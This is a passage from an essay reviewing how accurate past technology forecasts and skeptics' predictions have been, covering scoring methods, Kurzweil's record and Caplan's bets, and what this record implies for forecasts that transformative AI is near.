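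Mullins compared the results with random guessing, assuming that every event happens at some point in a 59-year period, with each year equally likely, and that guessers choose horizons of 1 to 36 years. The average horizon is then 18.5 years, which makes the average target 11.1 years wide (0.6 × 18.5), or 19 percent of the period. Mullins's own figure is 21 percent. Forecasts based on numerical trends did much better than guessing, at 48 percent, but those based on expert opinion were right only 16 percent of the time. The statistical test showed only that expert opinion wasn't clearly worse than guessing, although Mullins concluded that every method beat it.

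Mullins also found that the 236 events the analysts could date were as likely to come early as late, which is surprising given the long delays to fusion, machine translation and gene therapy. But this comparison leaves out 187 other forecasts, including those whose events never happened, and 12 that missed by more than 23 years, apparently all late. Such omissions can be misleading. For example, the events that experts correctly foresaw came six years early on average, but only about a third of the events they predicted had happened at all.

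### Why the results differ so much

Kott and Perconti used the standard that was easiest for a technology to meet. They rated a forecast entirely true if a system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. Flying cars met that standard long ago. Kott and Perconti had a good reason to ignore adoption, because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in large numbers. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, instead predicts when 30 percent of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. It has reported average errors of one to three years on ten-year forecasts, though it seems to rely on experts' opinions about when adoption reached that level.

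In the military study, partial credit affects the success rate less than the choice of standard does. If Kott and Perconti had counted only forecasts that scored above 0.5, their success rate would have been 73 percent instead of 76. They also offer a much looser measure, which counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to a promising area of research, and 89 percent of the forecasts met it. Forecasts of fusion power from any decade since the 1950s would meet it too. Partial credit matters much more in the Japanese surveys, where "partly realised" topics make up most of the successes.

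The choice of forecasts also has a large effect. Fye and Mullins used the same rule, but technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded 14 percent of the time in Fye's study and 37 percent in Mullins's, which drew on documents that Open Philanthropy had picked partly for their rigor. Kott and Perconti excluded vague predictions. The Japanese assessors of the 1971 survey checked 530 of its 644 topics and found that 64 percent had arrived at least in part. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast*, they seem to have included topics forecast for 1992 or later only if these had already come true, which would have raised the score.

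Some of the forecasts were easy to get right. One of the 81 military predictions made around 1999 was that a mortar round would be precision guided, but Soviet forces had already used laser-guided mortar rounds in Afghanistan in the 1980s. Other predictions on the list contradicted each other. One writer expected high-power lasers on combat aircraft and another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or vehicles, so one of them was almost bound to be right.

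Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 1981 study of mental health care, in which 13 of 18 predictions (72 percent) for the next 30 years were correct. But half of the predictions were that something would not happen, and someone guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

None of these studies counts the technologies that arrived without its forecasters predicting them. Suppose a forecaster names 100 innovations and 45 arrive, but so do 155 equally important ones that were not on the list. The forecaster's accuracy is 45 percent, but the list included only 22.5 percent of the important innovations that arrived. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap and consider such omissions as serious as false predictions. In a review of Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions, Scientific American notes that even he did not foresee the internet.

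### Information and physical technologies

Albright found that forecasts about information technology did much better than others, as did Kott and Perconti. In the military study, forecasts about technologies for collecting and processing information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, scored 0.87 on average. Forecasts about technologies with mainly physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Of the 38 information forecasts, 36 earned at least half credit, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 tries.

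Albright suggested that people in 1967 could already see computers steadily getting cheaper and more powerful, so they only had to assume the trend would continue. That fits the evidence on learning rates, because manufacturers make chips in enormous numbers and improve them quickly. Kott and Perconti are more cautious, calling the reasons "far from obvious". Albright's 80 percent may also rest on few cases, since 100 forecasts across nine fields average only about 11 per field.

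The Japanese results support half of the pattern. Predicted technologies in transport and energy were among the least likely to arrive, and cost and technical problems were common reasons for failure. But the most successful fields were the environment, safety, health and the life sciences. In communications, some predicted technologies failed to arrive because a different technology had already met the same need.

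A steady trend in hardware isn't enough to predict what people will do with the hardware. Patrick Dixon, a British futurist, correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Early AI researchers were also forecasting an information technology, and the dates they predicted were decades too early even though computers became far faster.

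### Is the record of futurists "fine"?

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky is more optimistic about long-range forecasts than most people who have studied them. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score non-fiction predictions by three science fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour people known for correct forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's success rates leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses, but the last column counts both as wrong.

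| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's results impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke did well overall, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, excluding one ambiguous case.

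Karnofsky concluded that thoughtful long-range forecasters are right often enough to deserve attention, even if they are too confident. On this view, Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent accuracy was respectable, but they were overconfident in expecting more than 90 percent.

Luu, a software engineer who has written a long analysis of futurists, accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up". Luu thinks a near miss is still a miss, and that Arb gave credit for statements that weren't predictions. In one passage that Arb marked "unambiguously right", for example, Asimov merely asks whether computers would make sport too predictable to be interesting. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

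Luu graded a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and read each prediction literally. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and Dixon 10 percent, while several others made predictions too vague to grade. Luu found better forecasters elsewhere, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his subject in depth, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. But Luu chose these better forecasters from memory, because they had done well, and admits this could bias the comparison.

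Near misses can't explain most of the disagreement. Counting every doubtful case as wrong lowers the three writers' scores by only three to ten points, and Luu accepts that they would still do significantly better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. The two sides differ more in which forecasters they chose and how literally they read them. Judges can disagree even when they use the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model apply Arb's scoring system to an article by Asimov. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both identified, and it generally scored more harshly than Arb did.

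Luu makes a good case that Arb's percentages are too generous, but not that the writers were guessing blindly. Neither Luu nor Arb has a benchmark for how well an informed person of the time would have scored, so calling the record "fine" depends on how hard the predictions look today.

### Ray Kurzweil: 86 percent or 7 percent

Kurzweil has perhaps the most disputed record of any futurist. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, reported that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", or off by a year or two, for a total of 86 percent. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found that 4 of the 59 ratable predictions were correct, or 7 percent. Adding three borderline cases would raise this to 11 percent.

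The two figures don't cover exactly the same predictions, but a difference this large probably comes mostly from how the predictions were graded. Kurzweil expected telephones in the early 2000s to translate between languages. Phone translation worked very badly then, so Luu marks the prediction wrong. Someone grading the general direction could mark it right, because phone translation did later improve.

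Stuart Armstrong, who also studied early AI predictions, organised a third assessment, in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. The predictions for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong. For 2019, 52 percent of the ratings were "false" and 12 percent were "true".

Luu objects that volunteers skipped many questions, so their ratings can't simply be added up. When each prediction's ratings are averaged instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 round to "true". However, averaging makes any extreme score rare. If four volunteers rate a prediction 1 for true and a fifth rates it 5 for false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the share of predictions rated "false", from 52 percent when ratings are added up to 30 percent, or 32 of the 105. Luu's 3 percent therefore understates the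 predictions' accuracy. The volunteers' verdict, mixed at ten years and poor at twenty, seems the fairest of the three assessments, though few volunteers rated the whole list.

The percentages also don't show how bold each prediction was. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as the prediction that no economic collapse would halt growth. His bold predictions did worse. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had changed the date to 2029, so in 15 years the forecast had slipped by 18 years.

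### Why these exercises teach less than hoped

Muehlhauser wanted to know how much Open Philanthropy could trust its own long-range forecasts, but concluded in 2019 that past exercises offer little guidance. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the analysts found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

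Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed to be 50 percent sure of each, but badly overconfident if they claimed to be 90 percent sure. Researchers usually can't compare the results with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line drawn through past data. Mullins did compare forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find the comparison convincing. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts.

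One forecasting method may score better than another for reasons unrelated to the method. Half of the successful trend-based forecasts in Mullins's study came from a single NASA document about space. Without that document, the success rate of trend-based forecasts falls from 48 to 37 percent, about the same as for computer models.

Muehlhauser considers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments much more rigorous, but most questions in the best-known one had horizons of only one to six months. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Muehlhauser found that the decline was smaller than expected, and the questions were mainly about politics and economics, though people often cite the result as a limit on all forecasting. Open Philanthropy decided to keep recording numerical forecasts about its own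 grants, but these will take at least ten years to provide a long-range record.

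## How often have skeptics who expected no change been right?

Nobody has measured how often skeptics were right across a fair sample of heralded technologies. Mullins's data, for example, included no forecasts that something would not happen. In *Futurism's Track Record*, a blogger who had tracked down many old technology predictions wrote that a systematic survey would be "nice (and expensive)", and offered only impressions. The available evidence suggests that skeptics have usually been right to doubt predicted dates but often wrong to say that a technology would never arrive.

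The studies of positive forecasts give a rough idea of how often someone who rejected every forecast would have been right. They found success rates of 14 to 76 percent, so the skeptic would have been right no more than 24 to 86 percent of the time. The real figures would be lower, because some of the studies also counted a forecast as a failure if the technology arrived too early.

### Forecasters against a "no change" rule

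The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a better test. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but the evidence that it beat "no change" is weak, and it did not beat the trend.

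This is a good result for skeptics, though it partly reflects the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and a forecast of "no change" will score well on any such list.

The rule would have done badly on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

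| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same superforecasters and experts expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The machines had already captured roughly that amount in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

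A general habit of doubt or enthusiasm can't explain errors in both directions. The participants needed to know which technologies were moving quickly, and the superforecasters had no advantage in that. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes similar misses in contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 to 2023, in which people forecast scores on AI benchmarks. Of the groups compared, superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated the scores by the most. Their forecasts were still too low a year later, although those of machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. Both sets of results come from one fast-moving field in a few unusual years, so they don't show that superforecasters underestimate technology in general.

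Forecasters on public platforms, by contrast, seem to expect too much technological change. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million questions on four platforms, which found that events given a probability of *p* percent happened about *p* percent of the time. But the Israeli science site Hayadan reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of technology events and military conflicts. A skeptic who slightly lowered every technology forecast would have been more accurate.

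Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, suggest one reason for such a bias. If a technology arrives, an optimist gets the credit at once, while a skeptic has to wait until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of the error, and the forecaster cares more about scores that come early. If *p* is the true chance of arrival, *q* the chance of an early arrival, and *r* the extra weight on early scores, the forecaster's best answer is

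(*p* + *qr*) ÷ (1 + *qr*)

Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving, half of that chance falls early, and early scores count double (*r* = 1). The forecast with the best expected score is then 0.15 ÷ 1.05, or about 14 percent. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that participants in a Metaculus tournament shifted their forecasts in this way.

### Bryan Caplan's bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has the best-known record of betting against bold claims. Gelman writes in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* that Caplan reported winning 23 bets out of 23. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), he still had not lost a bet by March 2024, though he expected to lose one eventually.

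Caplan chose his bets carefully. The list in Caplan (2016) begins with a wager of $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not become US president, which few people would have refused. Most of the others were at even odds, and Gelman thinks Caplan's skill lies in choosing "what pitches to swing at". Caplan takes an unrealistic claim that someone has made and turns it into a precise bet. One of Gelman's readers points out that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down.

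Caplan was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left on 31 January. When his record stood at 20 wins and no losses, a writer for Econlib would have expected about 16 wins simply because he took the more rational side. If each bet had an independent 80 percent chance, he would win all 20 only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰), so either his bets were safer than they looked or luck helped a great deal.

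A newer scorecard also rates Caplan highly. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database in which AI finds and scores old predictions. Tabarrok ranks first because the ranking favors people who made many predictions, but Caplan was more accurate. Tabarrok warns that the AI sometimes mistakes comments on current events for predictions.

Most of Caplan's early bets were about politics and economics, so they are weak evidence about heralded technologies. But in January 2023, just after ChatGPT scored a D on his labour economics exam, he bet that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan justified the bet by writing that the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering is at least 95%".

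Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, an A, on the exam on which ChatGPT had scored a D. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted. He did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning through luck.

Caplan offered no list of technologies to support the 95 percent figure, which is higher than the failure rate in any of the studies of positive forecasts. Those studies do not refute it, because they mostly measured whether a technology arrived, not whether it lived up to its promoters' claims. But nobody has counted the cases, so the figure is only an impression, and Caplan relied on it even though he could have looked at how quickly AI exam scores were rising.

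### The skeptics' worst misses

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, made perhaps the most famous skeptical error. In an October 1903 essay, he wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. He considered this as well established as any physical fact. The Wright brothers made their first powered flights that December, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909.

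Newcomb pointed out that if engineers double every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. He concluded that a machine large enough for a person would have trouble staying in the air. But lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry the doubled load by flying 41 percent faster. Engineers can also make a wing larger without making every part thicker.

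Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made a better-founded mistake. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine", according to The Times (other newspapers worded it slightly differently). Physicists were then firing protons at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released. Rutherford was right about that method, but he did not foresee a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of this soon after reading the report, and a reactor was running nine years later.

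Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, named these two kinds of error in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A failure of nerve happens when people have the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead, as with Newcomb. A failure of imagination happens when the vital fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for it, as with Rutherford. Clarke also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist "states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong".

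Clarke's evidence does not fully support his law, because he collected cases where skeptics were wrong. Scientists who were right to dismiss an idea, such as perpetual motion machines, are rarely remembered for it. Some of the best-known skeptical quotations are also doubtful. Lord Kelvin is said to have declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, but the quotation has no known source from the time. He did write in an 1896 letter that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any flight except ballooning. Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, almost certainly never said that everything that can be invented has been invented.

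Official forecasts of solar power are a more recent and better documented example. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12 percent a year, while actual growth was about 40 percent. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, and it did expect solar power to grow. But it underestimated the pace again in later years, even after its earlier projections had proved too low.

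### Scoring the skeptic's three claims separately

Newcomb said something close to "never", while the energy agency in effect said that solar power would not matter much by 2030. Because a single score for skeptics would mix these claims, the table applies each one separately to the ten technologies covered in earlier sections. "Not by then" refers to the dates in the best-known forecasts, and "never" means that nobody would ever build a working version and put it to use.

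| Technology | "Not by then" | "Never" | "It will not matter much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Right | Open | Open |
| Cold fusion | Right | Right so far | Right so far |
| Flying cars | Right | Wrong | Right so far |
| Nuclear power | Right | Wrong | Mixed |
| Supersonic airliners | Right | Wrong | Right so far |
| Early AI (chess, translation) | Right | Wrong | Open |
| Molecular assemblers | Right | Open | Open |
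| Videophones | Right | Wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Driverless cars | Right | Wrong | Open |
| Gene therapy | Right | Wrong | Open |

Skeptics who said "not by then" were right in every case, but this shows very little because people remember these technologies for having disappointed. The same bias should have favored skeptics who said "never", yet they have already been proved wrong in seven cases out of ten. Cold fusion is the exception, and there the skeptics had a physical argument about missing neutrons. Without such an argument, predictions of "never" have usually been wrong.

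*Futurism's Track Record* reports its writer's impression that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. It says futurists judge feasibility better, but they tend to predict dates that are too early and have little ability to foresee which products will sell or how society will change.

The claim that a technology will not matter much is the hardest to score. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes an unusually clear attempt to test it for AI. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, inflation-adjusted world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Ignoring the delay in payment, Karnofsky needs only a one-in-six chance of winning to break even, so taking the bet doesn't show that he thinks such a change is likely.

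Output would have to grow by 7.2 percent a year to quadruple in 20 years. If it grew by 6.5 percent a year, about double the recent rate, it would reach only 3.5 times its starting level and Caplan would win. He says he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. A win for Caplan would therefore support the view that the predicted growth would not arrive by then, but it would be weak evidence that AI did not matter.

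### What different scores reward

Suppose promoters herald 100 technologies and ten arrive on time. A skeptic who predicts that none will is right about 90 of them, but has shown no ability to tell which ones will arrive on time.

Forecasters who give probabilities allow a finer comparison. The Brier score is the average of

(*X* − *G*)²

where *G* is the probability the forecaster gave and *X* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For someone who gives every technology a 2 percent chance, the score is

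(10 × 0.98² + 90 × 0.02²) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.096

The logarithmic score instead adds up the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same person, the total is

10 × ln 0.02 + 90 × ln 0.98 ≈ −41

Totals closer to zero are better. The last row of the table describes someone with a modest ability to tell which technologies will arrive. This person gives 20 technologies a 40 percent chance each of arriving, and eight of them do. They give the other 80 a 2.5 percent chance each, and two arrive.

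| Forecast | Right as a yes-or-no answer | Brier score | Logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for all | 90 | 0.100 | Minus infinity |
| 2% for all | 90 | 0.096 | −41 |
| 10% for all | 90 | 0.090 | −33 |
| 60% for all | 10 | 0.34 | −88 |
| 40% for 20, 2.5% for 80 | 90 | 0.068 | −23 |

Believing the promoters is by far the worst policy on every measure except the logarithmic score. On that measure, a forecaster who gives each technology a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty for ruling out an event that happens.

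A forecaster who gives each of 100 technologies a 2 percent chance of arriving gets nearly the same Brier score as one who gives each a 10 percent chance, although the first expects two arrivals and the second expects ten. Their logarithmic scores differ much more. A gap of 8.4 between their totals means that the 10 percent forecaster gave the actual set of outcomes about 4,600 times as high a probability. A skeptic can therefore have a respectable Brier score while underestimating the chance of change fivefold.

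A yes-or-no count would also hide the most useful forecaster in the table. That forecaster never gives any technology more than a 40 percent chance, so they get the same 90 right answers as someone who pays no attention.

Judging forecasters only by dramatic events causes the opposite problem, which Hoga and Lehmann discuss as the "Forecaster's Dilemma". After a financial crisis, people praise whoever predicted it, including those who always predict one. If critics looked only at the ten technologies that arrived, the 60 percent forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.16 and the well-calibrated 10 percent forecaster would have a worse score of 0.81. Lists of blunders by skeptics such as Newcomb have this flaw.

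### Heuristics that almost always work

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes people who follow the skeptic's rule without admitting it. One is a futurist who dismisses every new technology and is nearly always right. Alexander suggests replacing him with a rock bearing the words "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING". The futurist looks like an expert, but anyone who consults him about a particular technology learns nothing they did not already know.

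Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander's essay, disputes his claim that such a futurist would have the best score. The first big change ruins the record of anyone who gives every change almost no chance. The 100 technologies support this objection, since forecasting 10 percent for every one scores better than forecasting zero or 2 percent. But the tournament shows that Alexander was partly right about real competitors. Most people do not know the base rate and often expect too much change, so a crude rule can beat them even though better-calibrated forecasts would beat the rule.

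Mowshowitz also argues that "nothing ever changes" is hard to turn into a forecast. In 2009, no change in solar power could have meant the same total capacity, the same number of new panels each year or the same percentage growth. Constant percentage growth would have meant a boom. The tournament's "no change" and "current trend" rules differ in the same way, and both can sound cautious.

Alexander's strongest argument is about several experts using the rule. Suppose the base rate for an arrival is 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and two experts each report independent evidence that cuts those odds to a third. The odds should fall to 1 to 81, or about 1 percent. But if both experts merely remembered that most heralded technologies fail, which the base rate already reflects, the chance should still be 10 percent. Counting their agreement as evidence is the same mistake as counting Joy,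 Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as three independent sources of evidence for assemblers.

People who always predict "no change" can also gain influence they have not earned. Alexander imagines a volcano with a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting each year. A ruler's adviser who always says it will not erupt has a 97 percent chance (0.999³⁰) of being right throughout a 30-year career. Advisers who study the lava will sometimes raise false alarms, and the ruler will tend to promote those who never do. Eventually, nobody at court may be watching for signs of a real eruption.

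How much this matters depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to prepare for each of the 100 technologies, and loses $20 million whenever one arrives and it is unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of arrival is above 5 percent. If ten arrive, a company that believes the 2 percent forecaster prepares for nothing and loses $200 million, while one that believes the 10 percent forecaster prepares for everything and spends $100 million. A company does best with the forecaster who can partly tell which technologies will arrive. It prepares for 20 and misses two, for a total cost of $60 million.

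With these costs, a company that trusted the 60 percent forecaster would also spend $100 million, so believing the hype would cost it no more than knowing the true base rate. If being unprepared cost only $2 million, it would still spend $100 million, while a company that ignored every promise would lose $20 million. "No change" is therefore a sensible default when a missed arrival costs little, but if a missed arrival is very expensive, following a skeptic who is right 90 times out of 100 can still cost a company a lot.

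## What does this record imply for claims that transformative AI is near?

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also reports that Elon Musk expected AI to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cited experts who thought superintelligent AI, which would far outperform people, might arrive as soon as the next year.

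Anyone who knows the history of fusion and flying cars has an obvious reply:

1. Heralded technological revolutions usually miss their dates.
2. Transformative AI is a heralded technological revolution.
3. Transformative AI will therefore probably miss its date.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that heralded technologies usually miss their predicted dates is broadly right. In three of the five large collections of old forecasts, fewer than half came true on time, and the other two used lenient standards. But the strictest studies also counted early arrivals as misses, so the record is also a reason to doubt a skeptic's confident forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2080.

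Transformative AI is heralded, but predictions of when it will arrive differ. The date Musk predicted has passed, Amodei's prediction runs to the end of 2027, and many experts expect human-level AI around the middle of the century. An argument against all of these dates at once cannot show which is most wrong.

The conclusion also assumes that AI is a typical heralded technology. That depends on the reference class, and each plausible choice has a flaw.

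| Reference class | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled physical technologies | Missed their best-known dates | People remember them because they disappointed |
| Information technologies | About 80% of one 1967 list judged accurate | Mostly forecasts of better machines, not of social change |
| AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s | Decades too early | Researchers have since replaced the methods |
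| AI benchmark forecasts since 2021 | Mostly too slow | Short horizons in one fast-moving period |

People who compare AI with fusion will expect a long delay, while those who compare it with computer chips will not. AI resembles chips in that companies can copy a finished program almost for free, but it resembles fusion in that nobody has yet built what people are forecasting.

### Has human-level AI always been 20 years away?

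Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested AI's version of the fusion joke, that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 257 AI predictions in their database, all made since 1950, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Experts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 predictions (34 percent), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39 percent). Experts' dates often differed by 50 years.

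The data did not support the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala were most troubled that 15 predictions had already failed and that the waits in those predictions were spread out much like the waits in all the others. They concluded that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors.

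AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this comparison is biased, because a prediction can have failed already only if it was made long ago or predicted a short wait. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, all three predictions from 1980 would have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. The average predicted wait is 16.7 years for those six failures, compared with 20 for all nine. If people had kept predicting in the same way, the failed predictions should have had shorter waits than the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two groups were similar, which suggests that later predictions differed from earlier ones.

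This is a good objection to the method, but it does not fully vindicate the forecasters. AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them much alike, except for six public statements from before 1980, which were all more optimistic than the overall median of 30 years.

Forecasters can also be reasonable in predicting the same wait year after year. If AI had a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait would be about 23 years (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5), and it would still be about 23 years a decade later if AI had not arrived. The wide disagreement among experts is better evidence than the constant wait that they did not know when AI would arrive.

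Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can schedule, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age hinted that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it 14 years later, so forecasts for problems that need insight can be too late as well as too early.

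### Are the dates slipping?

Fusion's expected date moved later for decades. For AI, the best comparison comes from repeated surveys of researchers who had published at leading conferences.

Predicted dates for AI also slipped at first. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts from 2016 and 2022 for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later in those six years. Many respondents seem to have chosen a number of years that sounded sensible, regardless of when they were asked. In 2022 they expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although the survey's judges agreed that it had reached that level in 2019. They also expected five other milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT met all five about three months after the survey.

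*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The expected wait therefore fell from 38 years to 24. In contrast, fusion's predicted date at best stayed the same for a decade.

AI therefore lacks the usual sign of a stalled technology, but that does not make the new date right. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for when machines could do every occupation, 48 years earlier than the previous survey's answer. Their opinions cannot have been very firm if the median moved that far in one year. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions also shows how much the wording matters.

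Some of the 2023 answers already look too cautious. The median researcher gave AI only a 5 percent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says those companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories wanted governments to develop ways to slow that research down, so they were not simply advertising.

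Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports less dramatic forecasts from a newer panel, surveyed that April and May. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all economically useful non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median year for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent chance and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

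The panel also forecast AI's effect on society, which bears more directly on whether AI will be transformative. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would be more important than electricity and comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. Both groups expected a larger effect than they had nine months earlier.

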